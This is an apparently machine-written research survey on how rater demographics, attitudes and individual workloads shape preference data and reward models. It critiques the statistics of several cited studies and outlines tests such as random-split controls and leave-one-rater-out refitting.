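The 4.5% for toxicity is much lower than the 26% for racist beliefs in the first study, partly because Hu and Collier divide by the variance in single ratings, which are much noisier than a person's average over five posts. Their regression also gives each trait one effect across all posts. If conservatives are more lenient about prejudiced posts and stricter about posts in African American English, the two tendencies partly cancel and politics appears to matter less than it does.

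A regression with one effect per trait mostly measures differences in how strict raters are overall, which cancel out when a rater compares two texts. It largely misses differences in taste, such as being stricter about one kind of text and more lenient about another. None of the ten datasets contains choices between two chatbot answers, so the table is a poor guide to how much demographics would explain in preference data.

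Collecting more traits can greatly increase how much of the difference between raters they explain. For *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 people in the UK first filled in a questionnaire on 47 traits, including personality, trust in news outlets, mood and how easily they become emotional. They then rated how strongly news posts on Facebook affected them. The traits explained 15.2% of the variance in ratings. Adding each person's identity to a model of the posts explained an extra 18.6%, so the traits captured about four fifths of the stable differences between people.

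Four fifths is probably an overestimate. Even 47 random numbers per person, used in place of the traits, would explain about a sixth of the differences between 291 people by chance. Asking people how emotional they are is also close to asking how emotional a headline makes them. Nobody has yet reported which of the 47 traits account for most of the explained differences.

Moral values may explain some differences between cultures in what people find offensive. In 2024 Davani and colleagues published D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. They also asked the raters about values such as care, loyalty and purity. They found substantial differences between regions and linked them to raters' individual moral values. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that D3CODE has an average of 32 ratings for each of its 4,554 messages.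 This allows much better comparisons on the same text than the usual five or six ratings. But differences between countries can also reflect raters' fluency in English or the kind of people who take on rating work there.

### When the effect of one trait depends on another

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, the same number as in the two parts of DICES combined. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But across all the conversations, there was no clear difference between Black and White raters. The overall gap depends on which topics a dataset covers, and it would have been large if many of the conversations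 had been about lynching.

The 252 raters came from the United States and India. Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models, which give a range of plausible values for every effect. Like the choice models in the previous section, these assume a hidden scale, here for how unsafe a conversation seems. The random part of a single judgement has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. When the model assumed that gender had the same effect for all raters, women rated conversations 0.22 more unsafe than men did, but the plausible range included zero. When the effect could vary by race, the gap was 0.24 among White raters, 0.69 among South Asian raters and −0.52 among East Asian raters, which means that East Asian women rated conversations as less unsafe than East Asian men did.

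These interactions may explain why studies of single traits find little effect, but the estimates are rough. The East Asian group had only 24 raters, and plausible values for the difference between its gender gap and that of White raters range from −1.46 to −0.08. The equivalent range for South Asian raters includes zero.

Demographics also left most of the variation between raters unexplained. In a model without demographic terms, raters accounted for more than a quarter of the total variance, and the standard deviation between them on the hidden scale was about 0.85. It was 0.90 with demographics added and 0.81 with interactions with race added as well. The comparison is imperfect because 44 raters did not report their race and may appear only in the first model. Homan and colleagues report that their predictors explained 28% to 30% of the variance, but those predictors included the phase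 of data collection, and the third phase used more harmful conversations.

The study estimates that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, but the plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they might have been less likely to do so. The multiplier is also doubtful because it comes from treating the model's coefficients as log-odds, which they aren't. The study had ten Indigenous raters in all and 48 White raters, so a comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more, which is several times larger than most gaps in this literature.

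The model behind that finding has 68 coefficients that involve a demographic trait. For five of them, the 95% range excludes zero, though chance alone would produce three or four such results. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe, and this result is hard to dismiss because its range is far from zero. The other four need confirmation from new raters.

### Fifty judgements from one person

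A sample that matches the population still includes few people from small groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset labeled by 1,484 people who were recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race and divided between four tasks. On a five-point scale, Black raters found the same Reddit comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did, while men and women hardly differed. People with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points less polite than people with a high school education did. On a reading test with right answers, people with graduate degrees did slightly better, which seems to reflect skill more than taste.

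Pei and Jurgens describe several of these differences as highly significant. Their regression has a term for each comment or email but not for each rater, so it treats 50 ratings from one person as though they came from 50 people. If the rater ICC were 0.10, the design effect would be 5.9 and the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times the reported ones. The gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would then fall from four standard errors to 1.7, which chance could easily produce. The estimated gaps would still be the best guesses available, but they would be much less certain.

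The results for age look like chance too. Compared with the youngest raters, those in their late fifties found comments about equally offensive, those aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher, and those over 65 scored them only 0.12 points higher. There is no obvious reason for sensitivity to jump at 60 and fall back at 65. The 262 raters were split into ten age bands of about 26 people each, so a few unusually strict raters could noticeably raise a band's average.

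### Four facts that identify a person

Even real group differences may be of little use for predicting individuals' ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models on ratings linked to the people who gave them. It combined five datasets, including the smaller part of DICES and two tasks from POPQUORN, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States.

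The researchers fine-tuned four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the exact rating a particular person gave. Each version had an output head like those in reward models. The first received only the text, the second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, the third received the text and the rater's ID number, and the fourth received all of this information. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points to measure how much results varied by chance.

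In all five tasks, adding demographics to the text improved the models' predictions of how raters from the training data would judge new texts. Adding raters' identification numbers instead improved predictions much more, and using both brought no further gain. For raters who had not appeared in training, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If a model had learnt how older White women tend to rate, it should have made better predictions for older White women who were not in its training data.

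Demographics helped because a rater's gender, race, age and education together often identify one person. Among the offensiveness raters, 17 were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had unique combinations with raters who had the most common ones, and found large gains for the first group but no consistent gains for the second. The model had learnt the habits of particular people and was using their demographics to identify them.

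The researchers also consider whether people with rare profiles have had distinctive experiences that really do shape their ratings. The failure with new raters is evidence against this, but they didn't test new raters with rare profiles separately.

The study is strong evidence against treating a demographic profile as a description of how someone rates. Statisticians call inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average the ecological fallacy. But the study doesn't show that different groups give the same average ratings. A gap of 0.29 points on a five-point scale will seldom change which score is most likely, so a model that accounts for the gap could make nearly the same predictions as one that doesn't. For offensiveness, the test on new raters also left only 183 people for training, too few to learn small differences between many groups. The inputs also didn't include the raters'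 beliefs.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions, while identification numbers made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski's team suggests the choice of dataset or model design may matter.

### Asking a model to answer as a group

Some researchers replace human raters with a language model asked to judge as, say, a Black woman with a college degree would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models on three of the five tasks above, comparing the models' ratings with those of real people in each group.

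| Task and group | How far the group's ratings were from the overall average | How far the profile moved the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The figures are on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from models with extra training to follow instructions. Adding a profile exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, created a difference for women where none existed, and shifted ratings in the wrong direction for Asian raters. When told to answer as a Black person, these models gave offensiveness ratings that were less like Black raters' than when they had no profile. Without a profile, they matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters.

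Profiles did help most of the models without that extra training. On offensiveness, however, these models rated the comments too high when they had no profile. The profiles for men and women both lowered their ratings, although real men and women rated very slightly above the overall average. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models understood the groups. The human figures for single texts also rest on little data, with about six ratings per text spread across all groups.

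Lai and colleagues compared four models with human raters in four content moderation datasets. All four models were misaligned with the same sociodemographic groups, which the researchers attribute to bias in the pretraining text. But they built each model's profile only from cases where it chose a label that no human rater had chosen, so the result describes the models' unusual judgements better than their typical ones.

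*Personas with Attitudes* (2024) also gave models invented personas, and found that psychological traits seemed to change the models' labels more than demographic traits did, at least for extreme personas. This resembles the finding about people's beliefs, but the effects were in opposite directions in the two models tested, so a developer who wants to know what a group thinks still has to ask its members.

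### What to ask raters

A questionnaire should start with opinions about whatever the raters will judge. For chatbot answers, it could ask whether people prefer short replies or thorough ones, prose or lists, sympathy before advice or advice alone, and how many warnings they want on a health question. It should ask about free speech and prejudice if the items include hateful text, and about politics if the items are political. It should also ask what raters know about the subjects they will cover, because some group differences come from skill.

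One question per attitude may be enough. For their second study, Sap and colleagues chose the question from each longer scale that had correlated most strongly with ratings in the first study. A developer who does this should test the chosen questions on new raters, because a question that did best in one sample will usually do worse in the next. Asking the questions in a separate session, some days before the rating starts, makes the questionnaire and the ratings less likely to affect each other.

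Demographic questions are still necessary for weighting and can reveal that a group is missing, but they cannot replace a permanent code for each rater and a few dozen judgements on randomly assigned items. In a test with 30 of the *iNews* raters, a language model given 32 of a person's past ratings predicted the exact new rating 44.4% of the time, and adding the person's traits still improved its predictions slightly. Detailed questionnaires may therefore add information that past ratings lack, even though age, gender, race and education did not.

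The developer can then measure how much the answers explain with the model for choices from the previous section. It would fit the model twice to the same raters, once without the traits and once with them, and compare the variance in taste:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sigma^2_{u,\text{without}} - \sigma^2_{u,\text{with}}}{\sigma^2_{u,\text{without}}}$$

If the variance in taste for longer answers fell from 0.25 to 0.23, the traits would explain 8% of that variance. Each trait's coefficient shows how much one group's taste for length differs from another's.

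A developer has to settle group sizes before recruiting raters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, it needs about 175 raters in each group, even if it measures every rater's habits precisely. A pool of 350 people could support one such comparison between two equal groups. Splitting the pool by race, gender and education together would leave many groups with only a few people, so the developer should choose the few comparisons that matter most and write them down before seeing any ratings.

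## Testing whether group differences survive training

A gap between two groups' average ratings may not appear in models trained on those ratings. Part of the gap may exist because one group rates more harshly overall, which cancels out when raters compare responses directly. A few thousand judgements may also be too few to change what a model learned in pretraining. The only way to find out is to train a separate model on each group's judgements and compare the models.

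### What a single model can absorb

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give a theoretical reason to expect some group differences to survive training. A model trained with DPO can learn the average taste of a pool, which depends only on the prompt and the answer, but not how individual raters deviate from that average, because the training formula has no term for who made each choice. If a company replaces half its raters with people from another group, the average may move, and the model can move with it.

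They tested this with 60 simulated raters, who chose between answers signed with first names that signalled a gender and a race. The raters' average bias towards the favoured names was about 1 in log-odds, which means a rater with that bias would choose a favoured signature 73% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. Training raised a model's probability of using a favoured signature from 0.5 to 0.96. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on the choices of MultiPref's real raters, its answers became longer.

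A preference that a pool of raters shares can reach the model and can grow stronger during training. It does not follow that two groups of real people would produce noticeably different models. Ferrara and colleagues know of no public preference dataset that has both rater identifiers and answers marked by gender or race, so they had to build their own.

### Eleven hundred raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran the most direct test with human raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and gave each person five items at random from a pool of 1,761. Each item was a prompt about gender with one answer, written by a model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told the model to be empathetic or to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy, so raters saw both kind and offensive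 answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per item.

Ali and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordinal multilevel model, which treats "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" as ordered categories without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The model has fixed terms for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and lets each rater have their own baseline. It has another term for "context", which seems to mean the instruction given to the answering model and not the individual item. Of the 70 coefficients for raters' traits, seven were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where three or four would be expected by chance alone.

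| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agreed, the first group's share would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
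| Black and White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The paper describes the first of these results as men rating answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a reduction in odds. If half the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. The abstract also gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. The correct figure is 27.1%.

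### Seven models for each group

Next, Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on toxicity ratings from women and another on the same number from men. They did the same with emotional-awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black raters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as present or absent. Two human experts scored 50 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time.

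| Models compared | Outcome | Pooled difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware.

The way the researchers processed the ratings mattered more. When they kept every rating, training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Averaging each item's ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, using one rating per item by 0.146, and using only the items on which everyone agreed by 0.039.

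Ali and colleagues report that a five-point scale works about 22% better than a two-point scale, and that keeping every rating works about 53% better than taking a majority vote. Both percentages compare reductions from an untrained model, whereas the group results compare two trained models. When trained models are compared with each other, the difference between five points and two is 0.044, only a little more than the gender difference of 0.035. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084. Part of these differences could come from the amount of data, since the two-point version leaves out neutral ratings and raters agreed fully on only about 15% of items. But averaging also leaves one label per item and did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the number of labels alone can't explain the majority vote's weak result.

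Training on different groups' ratings of one quality did not clearly produce differences in the other. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed similar emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional-awareness ratings from different political or ethnic groups showed similar toxicity (p = 0.50 for politics and 0.88 for ethnicity).

This null result is stronger in one direction than in the other, because training on one trait also changed the other trait, but not equally in both directions. Models trained on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings gained 0.083 in emotional awareness and became about 0.15 less toxic. If the political difference had carried over in the same proportion, it would have produced a toxicity difference of nearly 0.09, which the study should have detected. Training on toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.243 but raised emotional awareness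 by only 0.068. In that proportion, the gender difference would have produced a gap of only 0.01 in emotional awareness, too small to detect.

### Generous raters, less aware models

Conservative and Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Ali and colleagues did not test what caused this difference.

Generous raters may accept weaker answers. Suppose one group accepts anything that deserves at least 5 out of 10 on emotional awareness, and another accepts only what deserves at least 8. Training on the first group's ratings would not favor a 9 over a 5. This would also explain the gender result, which showed no reversal. Women were stricter, calling more answers toxic, and their models were less toxic. In all three comparisons, the stricter raters produced the model with the better score.

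But this depends on how Ali and colleagues built the pairs. They define the accepted answer as the one participants rated higher, and don't explain how they matched the two answers. If both scores came from the same group, that group's tendency to rate generously would cancel out, except where scores bunch at the top of the scale and raters no longer distinguish good answers from very good ones.

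The automatic scorer, GPT-4o-mini, could also have produced the reversal. Its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of liberal and White raters. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, models without a persona matched White raters' offensiveness ratings better than those of Black or Asian raters. Alternatively, the groups may value different kinds of emotional response, only some of which GPT-4o-mini scores as emotionally aware.

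Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Each rater could compare two answers to the same prompt, which would cancel out severity, so any remaining difference would have to come from taste. Members of both groups could also score the trained models' answers, to show whether the result depends on the scorer.

### Many models, one set of raters

Ali and colleagues don't report a random-split control, which would train models on randomly divided sets of raters to show how much two models differ by chance. They also don't report repeated runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training.

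Using seven models only partly makes up for this. The p-values come from a method that treats the models as a sample and measures how much the result varies between them. A small p-value means that an eighth model trained on the same people's ratings would probably show a similar difference, but not that a model trained on ratings from different liberals and conservatives would. If the liberals who gave the ratings happened to be unusual, all seven models would have learnt the same unusual preferences.

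Ali and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 general-knowledge questions unrelated to emotional awareness, and the results give a rough idea of the noise from training. The liberal-trained version scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the conservative-trained version for Qwen3-14B, but 2.7 points lower for Wizard-Vicuna-7B. Across the seven models, the differences average almost exactly zero. Random differences between training runs therefore seem to cancel when pooled, and are unlikely to explain a five-point difference in emotional awareness. But pooling the models can't remove the effect of which raters happened to be in each group.

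The survey results allow a rough estimate of how much two models might differ by chance because of which raters were chosen. The sample had 138 Black raters. Judging by the p-value for the Black–White difference in emotional awareness, two random groups of 138 would typically differ by about 0.14 in log-odds, compared with the actual difference of 0.36. If differences between models are proportional to differences in ratings, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.018 between two models. Ali and colleagues found a gap of 0.046, which suggests a real effect, but with much less certainty than a p-value of 0.001 implies.

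The groups may also differ in traits other than the one used to define them. The regression adjusts for country and age, but Ali and colleagues describe matching the training sets only on the number of ratings. If most of the Black raters lived in the United States while many of the White raters were German, part of the apparent ethnic difference would be a difference between countries.

### How to run the test

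A developer who wants to know whether two groups would produce different models could proceed as follows:

1. **Use the same items.** Recruit equally many raters from each group and draw everyone's items at random from one pool. Choose the outcome and the expected direction before training.
2. **Use equal data.** Give every rater the same number of comparisons and every model the same number of training steps. Match the groups on country, language and any other trait that is not part of the question.
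3. **Train with several seeds.** Train each group's model at least three times and average the results.
4. **Add random splits.** Put all the raters together, divide them at random into two sets of the original size, and train and score models in the same way. Repeat this 20 times. Keep all of a rater's judgements in one set, because scattering them over both would make the sets too similar and the chance gaps too small.
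5. **Count sets of raters.** Each split gives one gap, however many prompts, seeds or base models went into it. Compare the gap between the real groups with the 20 random gaps.

If group membership makes no difference, the real split is just one more random split, and each of the 21 gaps is equally likely to be the largest. The one-sided p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random gaps at least as large as the real one}}{20 + 1}$$

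If the real gap is larger than all 20 gaps from random splits, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is the lowest p-value 20 splits can give, so they are barely enough for the usual 5% threshold. If one random gap is at least as large as the real one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 random splits.

Extra seeds can't replace extra raters. Write $V_R$ for the variance in outcomes between models trained on different random sets of raters, $V_T$ for the variance between training runs on the same data, and $k$ for the number of seeds. The gap between two models then varies by chance with a variance of

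$$2\left(V_R + \frac{V_T}{k}\right)$$

Suppose rater sets contribute a standard deviation of 0.015 and training runs contribute 0.020. With one seed, the typical gap due to chance is 0.035, as large as the gender difference in toxicity. Five seeds reduce it to 0.025, but even unlimited seeds would leave it at 0.021, because only larger sets of raters reduce $V_R$, the variance due to rater sets.

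With three seeds, 21 splits take 126 training runs, which is feasible for small open models but expensive for large ones. A developer could begin with reward models, which need no reinforcement learning. If the real gap is no larger than the random ones, the spread of the random gaps still shows how big a difference the test could have missed.

### A larger test with PRISM

Sana, Wu and Wells (*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, 2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on ratings from different selections of PRISM's raters. One selection was a panel of 145 people, drawn by lottery under quotas that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Another was PRISM's own US-representative subset of 230 people. They also trained on ratings from all 1,394 raters, once with ordinary weights and once with each person weighted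 by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

Sana and colleagues compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. With the largest Llama model, the panel version beat the version trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons and the 230-person version in 57.6%. The order was the same at all three model sizes. They conclude that more representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values.

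The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers drew only one panel and report no random panel of 145 people for comparison. Their margins of error come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they reflect how consistently it ranked one model's answers above another's, and would be just as narrow if a few unusual members accounted for the panel's success. Only 56 of the 145 members actually took part from the United States.

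The results for the weighted version also cast doubt on representativeness as the explanation for the panel method's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighting has the same training objective as the panel method, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the explanation, the weighted version should have done about as well as the panel method, but it beat the unweighted version in only 52.0% of comparisons. Even that small gain could have come from either representativeness or another change in the weighted version, which gave prolific raters no more influence than others of the same weight.

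The panel's advantage may instead come from its small size. All the models had the same number of training steps, so training used each pair about 20 times for the panel model and twice for the model trained on everyone. When the researchers shortened training for the two smaller selections, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Training on a few dozen random panels of 145 would show how much of the advantage remains.

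### Do traits spread to topics nobody rated?

The study by Ali and colleagues found no spillover between two qualities of answers, but it did not test spillover between topics. Such a test would train models on judgements about, say, recipes and then ask them about immigration. Two people posted a small experiment on a forum, which rejected it. They trained four copies of a small model on neutral PRISM conversations, each with raters from a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). None of the copies moved reliably towards the opinions of its own raters' country. This null result is weak evidence because the experiment used about 600 pairs per country and a model of half a billion parameters.

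The clearest positive result comes from an AI judge. Magistrali and colleagues, whose judge passed on a love of cats or lions through its choices between lists of numbers, used the same base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as both judge and student. The judge also didn't choose in the way a person would. For each prompt, the student wrote five lists, and the researchers calculated how probable each list was for the judge under two sets of instructions:

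$$\Delta s = \log P(\text{list} \mid \text{“you love cats”}) - \log P(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral})$$

The list with the highest value became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Nobody can calculate such probabilities for a human rater.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked 50 versions of the question about a favourite animal and counted how often the student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a second student, trained on the reversed choices, did. Chance would give 50%. After DPO, the first student's probability was higher on 96% of the questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas.

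The effect became erratic when the judge had to state which of two lists it preferred, as a person would. With the original model as judge, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 34% for pandas and 0% for cats. On every question, the student trained on the judge's actual choices showed a weaker preference for cats than the one trained on the reversed choices. A judge that had acquired the trait in earlier training produced 84% for lions but only 2% for cats.

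The results for cats also cast some doubt on the positive findings. A hidden preference for cats should not make a student like cats less, so something else must have separated the two students just as sharply. The margins of error cover variation between the 50 questions but not between training runs. Repeating the training with random choices would show how often two students end up 90 points apart by chance.

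A test with human raters would follow the steps above, using everyday items for training and opinion questions to measure the outcome. It would probably need far more than 600 pairs per group, because any effect on unrated topics is likely to be weaker than the effect on rated ones.

### Auditing finished models

Auditing a finished model's opinions takes much less computation than training new models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on multiple-choice questions, including some from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle used a standard formula to convert the scores into shares adding up to 100%, then measured how closely they matched the shares of people in real groups who chose each answer, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

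On PRISM's questions, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. But the best-matched groups were mostly the same across models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups and 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Asking a reward model to answer as a member of some group made little difference.

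Elle did not train any of the models and so could not vary the raters to test whether this result reflects who they were. Three of the seven models also come from the same project, OpenAssistant, which makes agreement between models less surprising.

The method may produce some of the agreement by itself. If a reward model scores three answers at 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives them shares of 9%, 24% and 67%. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 put the answers in the same order but give shares of 30%, 33% and 37%. A reward model with scores this close together will look most like whichever groups are most divided, whatever its raters believed. Running the same analysis on an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score would show how large this effect is.

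Any opinions an audit finds may come from pretraining rather than from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" first, and the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" first.

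Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference in values between the two was largest at the start. With 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The two became close only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from them. The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training. Because the preference data was identical, raters can't have caused the difference.

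The experiment tests one-word answers and does not vary the raters, so it doesn't show how much the raters contribute. The narrowing does show that enough preference data can change these values. Ali and colleagues had far less data. At five ratings per person, their training sets ranged from about 700 judgements by Black raters to 2,500 by men, so each model probably kept most of its original values.

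An audit can show the raters' influence if the base model stays the same and only the raters change. The developer would audit the base model first, then the versions trained on each group's ratings and on the random splits. If the groups' models differ by more than the random-split models do, the excess can be attributed to the raters. An opinion that all the versions share could come from pretraining or from tastes common to the whole pool, and only the audit of the base model could help tell which.

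## Tracing the influence of a single rater

The group tests in the previous section give every rater the same number of comparisons. In an ordinary project, some people rate for an afternoon and others for months, so a company can hire hundreds of raters and still get most of its data from a few. How far a single rater can shift a model depends mainly on their share of the comparisons and how unusual their taste is.

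### How few people supplied the early data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons. That person ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, all reflecting the same person's taste. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They then treated each ranking as a unit and averaged over its pairs, so a rater's weight in training depended on how many rankings they had made.

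Anthropic's early data also came mostly from a few raters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their raters. The researchers judged these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked. They did not select for agreement, and later found that their own choices matched the raters' only about 63% of the time. The project eventually collected about 162,000 comparisons, so if the concentration had stayed the same, the busiest 20 people would have made about 6,500 each on average.

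Both papers are from 2022, and later public datasets such as MultiPref and Community Alignment drew on far more people. Even with many raters, a disproportionate share of the comparisons can come from some of them. In Community Alignment, for example, some people made several times as many comparisons as the median rater.

### The effective number of raters

The precision of a pool's average taste depends, as explained earlier, on the effective number of raters. If rater $j$ did a share $w_j$ of the work, that number is

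$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

This is the number of equally busy raters who would give the same concentration of work. The squares come from the variance of a weighted average.

Suppose 20 of 200 raters do 80% of the work. Each of the 20 has a share of 4%, and each of the other 180 has a share of about 0.11%:

$$20 \times 0.04^2 + 180 \times 0.0011^2 \approx 0.0322, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1}{0.0322} \approx 31$$

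The 180 occasional raters barely affect the effective number. The earlier example had only 80 of them and also gave 31, and adding more could never raise it above 31.25. Unequal work among the 20 busiest raters lowers it further. If one of them did a fifth of all the work and the other 19 shared 60% equally, the effective number would be 17.

### How far one person can move the average

Let $t_j$ be rater $j$'s taste for longer answers, in log-odds, and let $\bar t_{-j}$ be the average taste of everyone else, weighted by workload. The pooled taste is

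$$T = w_j t_j + (1-w_j)\,\bar t_{-j}$$

Without rater $j$ it would be $\bar t_{-j}$. The shift that this rater causes is therefore

$$T - \bar t_{-j} = w_j\,(t_j - \bar t_{-j})$$

A rater who does 5% of the work and has a gap of 1.0 shifts the pooled taste by 0.05. If everyone else chose the longer answer half the time, the whole pool would choose it about 51% of the time. With the taste variance of 0.25 from the earlier examples, only about one rater in 20 would be at least 1.0 from the average in either direction.

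The formula is approximate because a reward model is fitted to raters' choices, and the rate at which raters choose an answer levels off as their preferences become extreme. In this example the fitted shift is 0.046. A rater who did 5% of the work and always picked the longer answer could shift an otherwise evenly split pool by only 0.10, however strong the rater's preference.

### Where the formula breaks down

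A rater who made 5% of all the judgments may have made them all on one topic. If Marta judged every question about medicines, her share there is 100%, and the model's preferences among answers about medicines could shift by the full difference between her preferences and the other raters'. The size of the shift depends on how much the reward model generalizes from other topics. A developer should therefore calculate each rater's share for each topic as well as for the whole dataset.

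As the first section showed, optimisation can also magnify a small shift. With $\tau = 0.1$, a shift of 0.05 in the score gap makes a fully optimised model give the longer of two answers 62% of the time instead of half the time. Some services have the model write several answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that small changes in the scores can then measurably change how often each answer is shown. If a long answer scores 0.97 and a short one 1.00, adding 0.05 to the long answer's score means it is always shown instead of the short one.

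Small changes in the data can also reverse near-ties in public model rankings, many of which use the Bradley-Terry formula. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003% of the judgements can change which model comes top. The researchers searched for the judgements with the most influence on the ranking, so removing the same number from one ordinary rater would usually have far less effect.

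### Removing a rater and refitting the reward model

The simplest test is to train the reward model with and without one rater's judgements. The developer chooses an outcome beforehand, such as the average score gap between long and short versions of the same answers, and measures it in both models.

Comparing one model trained with the suspect data to one trained without it proves little, because two training runs on identical data also differ. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a statistical test. The developer trains many models of each kind and checks how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. The test gives $\mu$, the shift between the two sets measured in standard deviations of the run-to-run noise.

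Suppose identical runs give length scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing Marta's data shifts the average by 0.05, so that $\mu = 1$. An 80% chance of detecting the shift takes about 16 runs with her data and 16 without. If the shift is half as large, it takes 63 of each. The developer can reuse the runs on the full data when testing other raters, but needs a new set of runs for each rater removed.

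Removing Marta's judgements also leaves less data, which could change the model by itself. To rule this out, the developer can instead delete the same number of judgements at random from the other raters, matched by topic, and train models on the remaining data with the same number of seeds. The developer can then remove other raters with similar workloads, one at a time, to see whether Marta's effect is unusual, much as the random-split control does for groups.

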